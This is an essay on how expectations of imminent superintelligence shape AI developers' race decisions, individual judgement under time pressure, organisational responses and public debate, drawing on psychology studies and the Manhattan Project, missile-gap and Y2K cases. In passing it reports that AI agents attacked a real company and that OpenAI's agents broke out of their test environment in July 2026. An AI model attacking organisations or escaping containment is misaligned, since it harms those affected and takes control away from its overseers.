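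Giving evaluators access does not by itself slow AI development. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

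Anthropic's leaders expected very powerful AI within a few years both in February, when they weakened their promise to pause, and in September, when they called for a slower pace. By then, AI agents had attacked a real company, and OpenAI was willing to match some of Anthropic's commitments. This suggests that a belief in imminence can lead to either haste or restraint, depending on what developers think their rivals will do and who will bear the consequences of an accident. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits, which a developer in a trust dilemma would want because a law would also bind its rivals. A company near the front might also want them because they would make it harder for others to catch up.

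## What time pressure does to individual judgement

In the models of a race, developers reason correctly from what they believe about their rivals. People who think time is short may reason worse than usual, even if they are right about the time. Psychologists have studied time pressure for decades, mostly with small tasks and limits of a few seconds or minutes. Their experiments suggest that it has several separate effects, rather than simply making people reckless. Some of these effects did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiments.

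### Choosing the urgent task

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose a worse-paid task because it seemed more urgent. The Press Herald describes one in which 124 participants chose between writing a product review that paid three chocolates and one that paid five. With no difference in urgency, almost everyone chose the one paying five. Another group was told that the review paying three had to be finished within ten minutes and the other within 24 hours, and 31% chose the one paying three. The work took about three minutes, according to Government Executive (2018), so the short deadline put nobody under real pressure. In another version, people preferred an urgent task that paid $20 to one that paid $25.

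Zhu and colleagues concluded that urgency has an appeal of its own. They designed the experiments to rule out good reasons for doing urgent tasks first, such as that they are often easier, that they bring rewards sooner, and that the important task can usually be done afterwards. People who felt busy were more likely to choose the urgent task.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Zhu's study, and the closest later work found the opposite mistake. In Wu (2024), *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, people played a game in which tasks had different deadlines and point values. Players who could plan the order in advance came close to the best possible score. Those who chose as they went along gave too much weight to the valuable tasks and scored worse. Wu's players ordered many tasks over several rounds, whereas Zhu's participants made a single choice for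 very little money, so false deadlines may influence people most when they have no reason to think hard.

Someone who expects superintelligence soon would make the same mistake by dropping a good project for a weaker one merely because it has an earlier deadline. If the good project would finish too late to be useful, dropping it is not a mistake. The experiments show only that people sometimes respond to a deadline that makes no difference.

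### Risk under a time limit

Other experiments give people a few seconds to choose between gambles. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann ran two of these for *Tempus fugit* (2013). A time limit did not change how people gambled for gains, but it made them more cautious when they could only lose. When they could either win or lose, it made them both more afraid of losses and keener on gains, depending on how the researchers described the gamble. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry care especially about their overall chance of breaking even.

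Later studies disagree about losses. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, also found that hurried people were more cautious, but only when they read a description of the odds. When they learned the odds by playing repeatedly, time pressure made no difference. The largest of these studies, *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), involved more than 1,700 people in three countries and compared those who had to answer within seven seconds with those who had to wait before answering. The hurried group took more risks to avoid losses. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern, and its eye-tracking data suggest that hurried people looked at less of the information.

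| Study | Gambles for gains | Gambles over losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | no change | more cautious |
| Wegier and Spaniol, odds described | slightly less cautious | more cautious |
| Wegier and Spaniol, odds learned by playing | no change | no change |
| *The effect of fast and slow decisions* | more cautious | more risk-taking |
| *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects* | more cautious | more risk-taking |

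Time pressure makes people take more risks in some experiments and fewer in others. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (2024), a meta-analysis, combines 213 effects from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure increased the appetite for risk in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. Much of the variation comes from differences in how the experiments were set up. For example, people took fewer risks when the time limit was vague than when it was exact. Some of it may also come from missing data, because people who miss the time limit may leave no answer to analyse. If slow people are also cautious, the remaining answers will make the group look bolder than it is. *Risk, Time Pressure and Selection Effects* examines this problem.

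Hurry may do more harm by making people worse at telling good risks from bad ones than by making them reckless. *Under Pressure*, a brain-imaging study with about 14 participants, offered them gambles to accept or refuse. When they had to respond urgently, they accepted 17% of the gambles that would lose money on average, up from 13%, and only 68% of those that would make money, down from 76%. They were about as willing as before to accept neutral gambles. Measuring only how often they gambled would have missed that they were choosing worse. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, but the result shows why it is too narrow to ask only whether time pressure makes people reckless.

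### Scarcity and narrowed attention

Time pressure can also affect judgement as a form of scarcity. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir (2012) had people play games with either a small or a large budget of guesses, shots or seconds. Players with small budgets concentrated harder and made better use of each shot. But when they could borrow from later rounds at interest, they were so absorbed in the current round that they neglected later ones, borrowed too much and scored lower than if they had been unable to borrow.

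Attempts to replicate the scarcity experiments have had mixed results. In the first of the original experiments, people with few guesses did worse on an unrelated attention test afterwards, which suggested that scarcity is mentally tiring. The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, did not find this effect in a much larger sample. When Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all their own experiments with more people, they also failed to reproduce the effect on attention, but they again found that scarcity led people to borrow more. In 2021, a team led by Michael O'Donnell repeated twenty published scarcity experiments, and only about a fifth produced a significant effect. The borrowing result is therefore better supported than the broader claim that scarcity impairs the mind.

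### When the outcome is frightening

Fear may distort judgement even without a time limit, by making people give too little weight to probability. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When other students considered the same chances of losing $20, their typical answers were $1 and $18.

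The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In a small experiment he ran, law students stated how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer. When the risk was ten times higher, the amounts were much less than ten times higher, and the difference was smaller still when the disease was described in gruesome terms. Sunstein argued that public fear of terrible but unlikely events can produce laws that do more harm than good.

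The evidence for this effect is also uncertain. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with thousands of participants in many countries, did not reproduce this preference. Other psychologists have suggested that the prices for shocks barely change because people find it hard to price a shock at all, which would have little to do with fear.

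Senator John Kennedy would take even a 1% danger from AI seriously. Because the possible loss is enormous, this doesn't necessarily mean he is neglecting probability. He would be neglecting it if he supported the same measures at 1% as at 50%. People can test themselves by writing down what they would do at several probabilities before looking up a forecast. If their answers are all the same, either the measure is worth taking at any of those probabilities or they are ignoring the probability.

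### When deadlines help

Deadlines also help people start, but a distant one can discourage them. In Zhu and colleagues' *The Mere Deadline Effect* (2019), people given a longer deadline inferred that the goal was harder, even when the deadline's length was arbitrary. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that this made them more likely to procrastinate and give up. A funder who says there are twenty years to make AI safe could discourage people in this way.

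The best-known evidence that deadlines improve work is weaker than its reputation. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published an experiment in which people had three weeks to proofread three texts, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. People given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters did better than those with one final deadline. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated this with 124 participants and twice the pay, and found no significant difference in errors found, lateness or earnings. Their almost identical trial with 120 people a year earlier had much the same result. Neither trial matched the original experiment exactly, because the original instructions were lost and had to be rewritten, and because Hyndman and Bisin used computers.

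Hyndman and Bisin also describe experiments in which deadlines did harm. In one, people could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% managed it when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In another, people put off the work until close to the deadline and then found it harder than expected. Hyndman and Bisin conclude that intermediate deadlines make people finish earlier but not better. Finishing earlier can still be very valuable for work on safeguards.

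Deadlines may reduce people's motivation. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* followed university students as their exams approached and found that their motivation declined but their studying did not. The paper suggests that guilt about not studying may make everything else less attractive. Students can recover when the exam period ends after a few weeks, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years have no set date after which they can expect to recover.

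### From seconds to years

None of the time limits in these experiments resembles a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in four years. Someone with four years can take a month to think, look for people who disagree and check their calculations. Experiments with seven-second limits are more relevant to an engineer who has minutes to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving training run than to a graduate choosing a career.

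The experiments on borrowing and on fear may carry over better, because neither effect obviously requires a clock. People who feel short of time for years can keep neglecting their health to save time now, much as the players borrowed time from the next round. But everyone agreed that the players' later rounds would happen, and the players got nothing from those rounds unless they left time for them. Someone who doubts that there will be a later round has a reason to borrow that the players lacked, and whether that person borrows too much depends on how likely the later round is.

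Very few studies seem to have directly examined how beliefs about AI timelines change careers, savings or education. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Forbes reported in 2025 that some students at Harvard and MIT had left their courses because they feared superintelligence, or wanted to work on it before it arrived. A handful of interviews can't show how common this is, or whether the same students would have left anyway for a start-up. A better study would give different forecasts to randomly chosen groups and compare what they do over the following years.

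Fear of nuclear war is a rough comparison. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls a well-known story that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to be dead. There is some evidence that ordinary people behaved similarly. In a 1993 study of American survey data, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found that people who had come to think nuclear war less likely tended to save more, though something else, such as general optimism, could have changed both answers.

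Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks AI will very likely kill everyone if developers build it reasonably soon, yet he advises readers to keep saving, have children and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. His main reason is that a normal future could still happen, and being unprepared for it would cause stress long before it arrived. A loan due in 2033 gives the borrower more to spend only if the world has ended by then or the borrower doesn't mean to repay. Americans can also withdraw retirement savings early, typically by paying a 10% penalty plus the tax due. Mowshowitz adds that people who have staked their finances or friendships on an early date find it harder to admit they were wrong. This is one writer's advice rather than a finding, but it shows that someone can expect catastrophe and still see a point in ordinary plans.

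### Salamon on emergencies

Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had met people who put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI risk as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022), she argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it.

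For a few hours, a person can get more done by skipping sleep, meals, exercise and time with friends. Salamon describes this as borrowing from the future. In an emergency that lasts a year, the harm from skipping them sets in before the emergency ends, so someone who wants to achieve as much as possible should usually sleep tonight. The limit is different for each, and most people can go without exercise for longer than they can go without sleep.

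Her other principle concerns general abilities, such as curiosity, varied skills, friendships and the habit of reading widely. Sacrificing them makes sense when a person knows exactly what would solve the problem. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a job that leaves them stupid. When nobody understands the problem accurately, general abilities are more likely to be useful than whatever the person would gain by giving them up.

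Salamon thinks that AI risk fails this second condition. She wouldn't be surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or in more than thirty, but her conclusion depends less on the date than on how little people know about creating safety. For all she knows, many people who are wearing themselves out on a particular plan, such as a more or less random machine learning internship, might contribute at least as much within five years by building up their abilities. Several people have also told her that AI safety work or effective altruism cost them the ability to have serious hobbies, as one would expect if guilt spoils everything except the work.

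An emergency can also be a wake-up call. After nearly dying, some people drop habits and obligations that never mattered to them, see more of their friends and try things they had been afraid to do. Salamon suspects that some people are drawn to AI risk partly because they hope for this kind of change. A wake-up call is almost the opposite of borrowing from the future, although both begin with the thought that time is short. She proposes distinguishing them by their effect on a person's long-term abilities. Someone who exercises, learns and faces awkward truths more than before has probably had a wake-up call, while someone who lives on stimulants and has no time for textbooks is borrowing from the future.

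A reader who reviewed the essay later admitted to finding emergencies attractive because they leave no choice about what to do. If a house is on fire, nobody has to weigh one good against another or feel awkward about asking for help. The reader also noted that declaring an emergency is an effective way to get attention, and so came to believe that real emergencies are much rarer than declared ones.

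Salamon's argument is open to several objections. General abilities, like degrees, may become useful too late if superintelligence arrives early. If nobody has a map, drawing one is urgent, and it may require long hours on alignment experiments more than broad interests. Parts of the map have also improved since 2022. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the company's engineers had a good idea of how to contain them. Working through a few nights to do so would meet both of Salamon's conditions. Her principles therefore work better for individual tasks than for AI risk as a whole.

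The evidence for her claims about burnout is also thin. She relies on people she has met and heard from, and doesn't compare them with people in equally demanding jobs. People who were already close to exhaustion may be more likely to join a movement that tells them the world is in danger. She acknowledges much of this, calling some of her opinions hard to justify. She also accepts that a few people with better plans than most might be right to work in ways that reduce their long-term capacity.

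### Whether to leave university

Suppose a computer science student has two years of her degree left, and a small AI safety organisation offers her a job. She thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive before she would graduate. She can stay, take a year's leave, or drop out. Trevor Levin's comparison of a master's degree with a policy job treated the choice as one or the other, but many universities would let her come back.

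She scores each option by how much good she expects to do. If superintelligence comes late or never, she gives 100 to a career with the degree, 97 to the same career delayed by a year of leave, and 80 to a career without the degree. If superintelligence comes early, only the work she does before then counts.

| Option | Arrives before she would graduate | Arrives later or never | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 50% |
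|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Take a year's leave | 6 | 97 | 78.8 | 51.5 |
| Drop out | 10 | 80 | 66 | 45 |

At 20% she should stay, though a year's leave is nearly as good. Leave becomes the best option once the chance of an early arrival exceeds one in three, and dropping out only above about 81%. If she thinks early work has three times the leverage she first assumed, she should triple the 6 and the 10. Leave is then best from about 14% and dropping out from about 59%. A frightened student who reacts the same way to 20% and 80% would miss these differences.

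The job might also be one of Salamon's random internships, which would change the 6 and the 10 to roughly zero. Staying would then be the best choice however likely an early arrival was, because leaving would make her worse off if superintelligence came late and no better off if it came early. The student should therefore find out what the organisation has achieved, and what she would be doing there in March, before she reads more forecasts.

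Suppose an organisation offers someone a job and wants her answer by Friday. The deadline is for filling the vacancy and has nothing to do with when superintelligence arrives, so she can ask for another fortnight. She can also ask herself whether she would still want the job if the offer stayed open until the summer. If she wouldn't, the deadline may be the main reason the job appeals to her.

If she stays, she can still make changes. She could take a machine learning course in place of one she chose only because it looked safe, ask a professor whether she can help with alignment experiments, and call the friend she has been meaning to call since September. She should also keep going to bed at a reasonable hour, because even if her most alarming forecast is right, she will need to think clearly for more than a week.

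## What a declared emergency does to organisations and public debate

A laboratory, ministry or newspaper that believes time is short has to act through many people. Some of them will hesitate to report bad news, repeat one another's warnings, or depend on the emergency for their budgets. Social scientists have described several ways this distorts what a group knows and does. The evidence is uneven, and some of the same processes help groups face real dangers.

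### Tightening up under threat

In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in much the same way, a pattern they called threat rigidity. Those under threat pay attention to fewer sources of information, and decisions move to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. The organisation then falls back on what it already does best, which for an AI company might mean training a larger model.

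Falling back on a practised response is often sensible, because it usually works better than an improvised one if the new threat resembles earlier ones. It does harm when conditions have changed so much that the old response no longer works. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper, points out that the prediction reverses when people blame the threat on their own organisation or don't expect to win. Then cohesion falls, leaders lose authority and people start to dissent. A company that fears a Chinese rival would therefore be expected to unite, while one that fears its own models may start to argue internally. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's public agreement with him fit this prediction, but two employees are weak evidence for it.

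Staw and his co-authors based the theory on existing research and ran no experiments of their own. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested part of it on 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer and then gave a final one. The partner was actually a man on videotape who usually disagreed with the student. He was introduced either as a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or as a seaman, whom the student outranked. Some students also expected tear gas to enter the room and believed that only their own score would count for the team.

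| Student's rank | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Below his partner's | 57% | 41% |
| Above his partner's | 73% | 60% |

The senior men listened more under stress, whereas threat rigidity predicts that they would listen less. The patterns had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether listening improved their decisions. Deference by juniors can be dangerous. In an earlier study described by Driskell and Salas, airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

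Control may also move towards the people who know most, instead of those with the highest rank. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, put 120 people into teams of a leader, an expert and a member with no power, and found that the members' nominations favoured the expert more when the expert was competent. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* studied whole organisations and found that threats had the effects researchers had predicted, but opportunities did not. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of this research and criticised many studies for ignoring the theory's assumptions. They call for research into which threats make organisations rigid, and under what conditions.

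Newspapers' response to the internet suggests that fear can lead an organisation to spend more without changing how it works. Nieman Reports' *Reporting on Business* describes interviews in 2000 with the online managers of 100 large newspapers, 54% of whom called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat. Yet about half the newspapers took more than three-quarters of their website's content from the printed paper. Clark Gilbert, a business researcher, concluded in 2005 that seeing a change as a threat makes companies spend money on it but also cling harder to their old ways of working. He recommended giving the new work to a separate unit.

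ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a later study of German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, supported his view only in part. It found that the prospect of a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt moderately in control. The prospect of a gain could also lead them to commit money, if they felt in control. If this applies to governments, one terrified of superintelligence might fund a safety institute but let it work exactly like existing agencies.

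### How repetition makes a danger seem likelier

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a different process. People tend to think an event is likely if examples of it come easily to mind. A vivid warning makes a danger seem more likely, so more people repeat the warning, and the danger comes to mind even more easily. Some people repeat the warning because they assume others know something they don't. Others have private doubts but repeat it to avoid looking callous or foolish. Campaigners sometimes start the process deliberately.

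A simple game shows how little evidence such a consensus can contain. An urn holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. If the first two both say "mostly red", the third should say the same even after drawing blue, because two red draws outweigh one blue. Everyone after that should also say "mostly red", so a thousand people can agree based on only two draws. If the urn is mostly blue, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both of those draws were red. When Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game in a laboratory in 1997, this pattern appeared in about three-quarters of the rounds in which it could have.

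The evidence that cascades shape policy comes mainly from case histories, such as Kuran and Sunstein's account of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump. Fear of illness there led to the evacuation of hundreds of families in 1978 and later helped to pass a national law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to health was weak. But the dump held thousands of tons of chemicals, and a study of a few hundred families could easily miss a real effect. Cases chosen because the alarm looked excessive also can't show how often alarms are false. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a neglected danger, and that reassurance can spread in the same way.

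The evidence in Coxon's thread stayed the same however many people read it. Likewise, a sceptic's remark that AI has hit a wall is no better supported after ten columnists have repeated it. Readers can judge such claims better by asking how many people checked them for themselves.

### When a threat to survival suspends the usual rules

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe another process, which they call securitisation. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that the audience would normally reject. For example, a president might say that a rival's superintelligence would end the country's independence. If Congress agreed, it might let data centres skip environmental review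 and let companies keep safety test results secret.

Buzan and Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can question a policy and voters can reverse it. But their theory offers no test of whether a threat is real, so it can't distinguish a justified wartime power from a pretext. The theory also applies to people who want AI development to stop. The draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team, for instance, would impose limits on research and chip ownership that few legislatures would accept in normal times.

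The research consists mostly of close readings of speeches and documents, and critics complain that the theory needs more detail on who the audience is and how to tell that it has agreed. Declaring an emergency often changes very little. The British House of Commons declared an "environment and climate emergency" in May 2019, but the government gained no emergency powers. Talk of superintelligence has also had modest results so far in the United States, where the accord signed at the White House in September 2026 was voluntary.

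### Who gains from an early date

Urgency can also spread without anyone lying, because people who proclaim it receive more money and attention. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect AGI within ten years and the other 80 expect it later. If journalists quote each researcher in the first group eight times as often as each in the second, two-thirds of the forecasts the public reads will be for AGI within ten years.

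Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, made the best-known accusation of this kind in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She describes an organisation that said AGI was probably coming within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help somebody build it sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Her other examples concern funding. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019, and his project later attracted European funding that Taylor puts at €1.3 billion. In 1982 Japan began a project to build reasoning computers. It cost about $400 million and missed most of its goals, but fear of it led American companies to form a research consortium and the Defense Department to start its own large programme.

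Taylor also thinks the field punishes its critics. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in the 1960s, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, researchers told him to offer a solution or make his case at scientific conferences. She argues that if only people with their own plan for AGI may criticise existing plans, every accepted criticism becomes another reason to expect AGI soon.

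Taylor did not think most people arguing for short timelines were consciously lying, and she called her own evidence suggestive. One reader objected that the word "scam" accuses people of fraud, while the essay mostly shows ordinary bias. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Needing donors may bias nonprofits, but it does not make them fraudulent. Taylor had also found the technical arguments for early AGI weak, partly because Marcus doubted that deep learning could reason. Seven years of AI progress in mathematics and programming make that judgement look much less safe.

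Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such expectations can survive without being met. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at a time too vague to check. In September 2024, for example, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean five and a half years (two thousand days) or nearly fourteen (five thousand). Belsunces Gonçalves argues that forecasts of doom attract money and influence just as promises of abundance do, because both present AGI as inevitable and the people building it as its proper guardians.

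The paper is a theoretical reading of public statements and does not test whether vague dates attract more investment than precise ones. It also wrongly places the open letter of March 2023 after Altman's Senate testimony that May. More importantly, it assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, which is much of what people disagree about. Its criticism applies far better to a phrase like "a few thousand days" than to a published probability distribution, which readers can score as the years pass.

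Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, suggests judging a strange idea partly by the people who hold it. He imagines visitors in funny robes who argue brilliantly that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. Even someone who couldn't refute them would be right to notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thinks AI alarm resembles a religion, with a godlike being, several routes to immortality, a duty to act now and a need for money. He recalls being told under communism that people had to endure hardship until the world was fixed. He also thinks that people who expect a scheming superintelligence start to imitate it, by seeking influence behind the scenes and treating others as pieces in a game.

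Gray's reply for MIRI, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), examines in detail whether the core idea is right before discussing how people argue about it. That is the better order, because a rule that rejects every strange-sounding claim will reject some true ones, such as the first proposals that physicians wash their hands between patients. Cegłowski also made technical arguments, some of which have become less convincing. He saw nothing in neural networks that a machine could improve repeatedly, but developers now use AI to help build newer AI systems.

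A speaker's motives affect how much a listener should learn from a claim. Suppose a listener thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A company raising money has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if that is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. The announcement should raise the listener's estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. The company's motive makes the announcement weak evidence for the claim, but doesn't make the claim less likely.

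A warning may be stronger evidence when the person giving it has something to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) If a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is near, and that such a person would speak out 30% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it weren't, the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 60%. But sacrifice mainly shows sincerity, and sincere people can be mistaken. If such a person would speak out 20% of the time when the danger wasn't near, the estimate should rise only to 27%.

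Many researchers with no obvious stake in an early date also take the danger seriously. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. But their combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people until 2047. The survey therefore gives more support to claims that the danger is serious than to claims that it is imminent. The respondents also read one another's work, so their answers are not independent.

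People can also benefit from denying urgency. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting doubt about the harm from smoking, and Belsunces Gonçalves notes that some prominent technology investors oppose regulating AI. One of them, Marc Andreessen, wrote in 2023 that if someone slows AI down, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". In 2025 his firm helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. A critic who has built a reputation on AI's failures would also find it embarrassing to change sides.

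### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, carefully calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but examined the reason for the project much less thoroughly.

In 1939 refugee scientists such as Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had just discovered that uranium atoms could split, and Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. The American project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, sent a scientific mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its members read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Further searches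 confirmed this by the following spring.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined the bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and asked to go home. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He rebutted most of their evidence, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

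Rotblat had asked others why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and some thought the debate about its use should wait until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have ended with the German threat, but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

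The physicist Robert Wilson organised a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss what the bomb would mean for the world. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued there that they should finish it so that the countries founding the United Nations would know such a weapon existed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientists had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Wilson later said he wished he had walked away when Germany surrendered. In July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. The petition did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

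There were serious arguments for continuing. The war in the Pacific was killing enormous numbers of people, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs did to end it. But these arguments were new, and the country had begun the project for a different reason. Groves had checked the original premise and learned that it was false, but nobody had decided in advance what to do if it was.

### Counting Soviet missiles

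The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American intelligence officers then had to estimate, with very little evidence, how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have.

| When | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Forecast, December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| Forecast, August 1958 | possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
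| Estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| Estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later accounts of the force in 1961 | about 4 launchers |

The 1958 forecast described what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles priority, but politicians and journalists tended to treat it as a prediction of what the factories would produce. The columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963 against 130 American ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Air Force, whose budget depended partly on the threat, favoured higher estimates than the Army and Navy did. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reinforced the belief in a gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

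President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that gave him good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. They also covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter, which satellites did in 1961. In February of that year, Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviets' favour, and the White House publicly contradicted him.

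The correction did not end the build-up. The journalist David Halberstam recounts that White House staff thought 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 McNamara had requested. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being fiercely attacked. The country eventually built slightly more than 950. Better information may still have prevented an even larger build-up, since some officers had wanted thousands more missiles. Others supported a larger force because they wanted one that could survive a surprise attack.

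### Repairing computers before 2000

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000 a program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. The US Social Security Administration began repairing its software in 1989, and most large organisations followed during the 1990s. They listed their systems, corrected the dates, set test machines' clocks forward and watched what failed. Common estimates of total spending are about $300 billion worldwide, a third of it in the United States.

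Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American officials lost some information from spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because a film appeared to be 100 years overdue.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the Y2K repair work had been unnecessary. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had done far less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious problems. He thought many organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared. The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who had led repair work for the accounting firm Deloitte, replied that programmers had found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. He also pointed out that countries which started late relied less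 on computers and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had already made elsewhere.

Both are probably right, but about different machines. The video shop could cancel the bill and fix its software in an afternoon, whereas a bank that lost track of millions of payments might not have had time to recover. Consultants who earned money from repairs and managers who feared lawsuits had reason to exaggerate, but a customer who doubted them could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed.

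### Checking, dissenting and stopping

| Case | Did anyone check the premise again? | Who could dissent? | What happened to the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | yes, and found it false | scientists, mostly in secret | it continued for a new purpose |
| Missile gap | yes, and corrected the numbers | officials with secret evidence; critics without it | it grew, though less than some wanted |
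| Year 2000 repairs | yes, machine by machine | anyone who could run a test | most of it ended within months |

People in all three programmes checked whether the original fear was justified, so checking alone doesn't explain why the computer repairs ended and the weapons programmes continued. The programmes differed in who could see the results and whether those results settled the question. A programmer whose system passed the test had nothing left to repair. Rotblat had to keep quiet about his reason for leaving, and McNamara could not get Congress to accept the satellite evidence.

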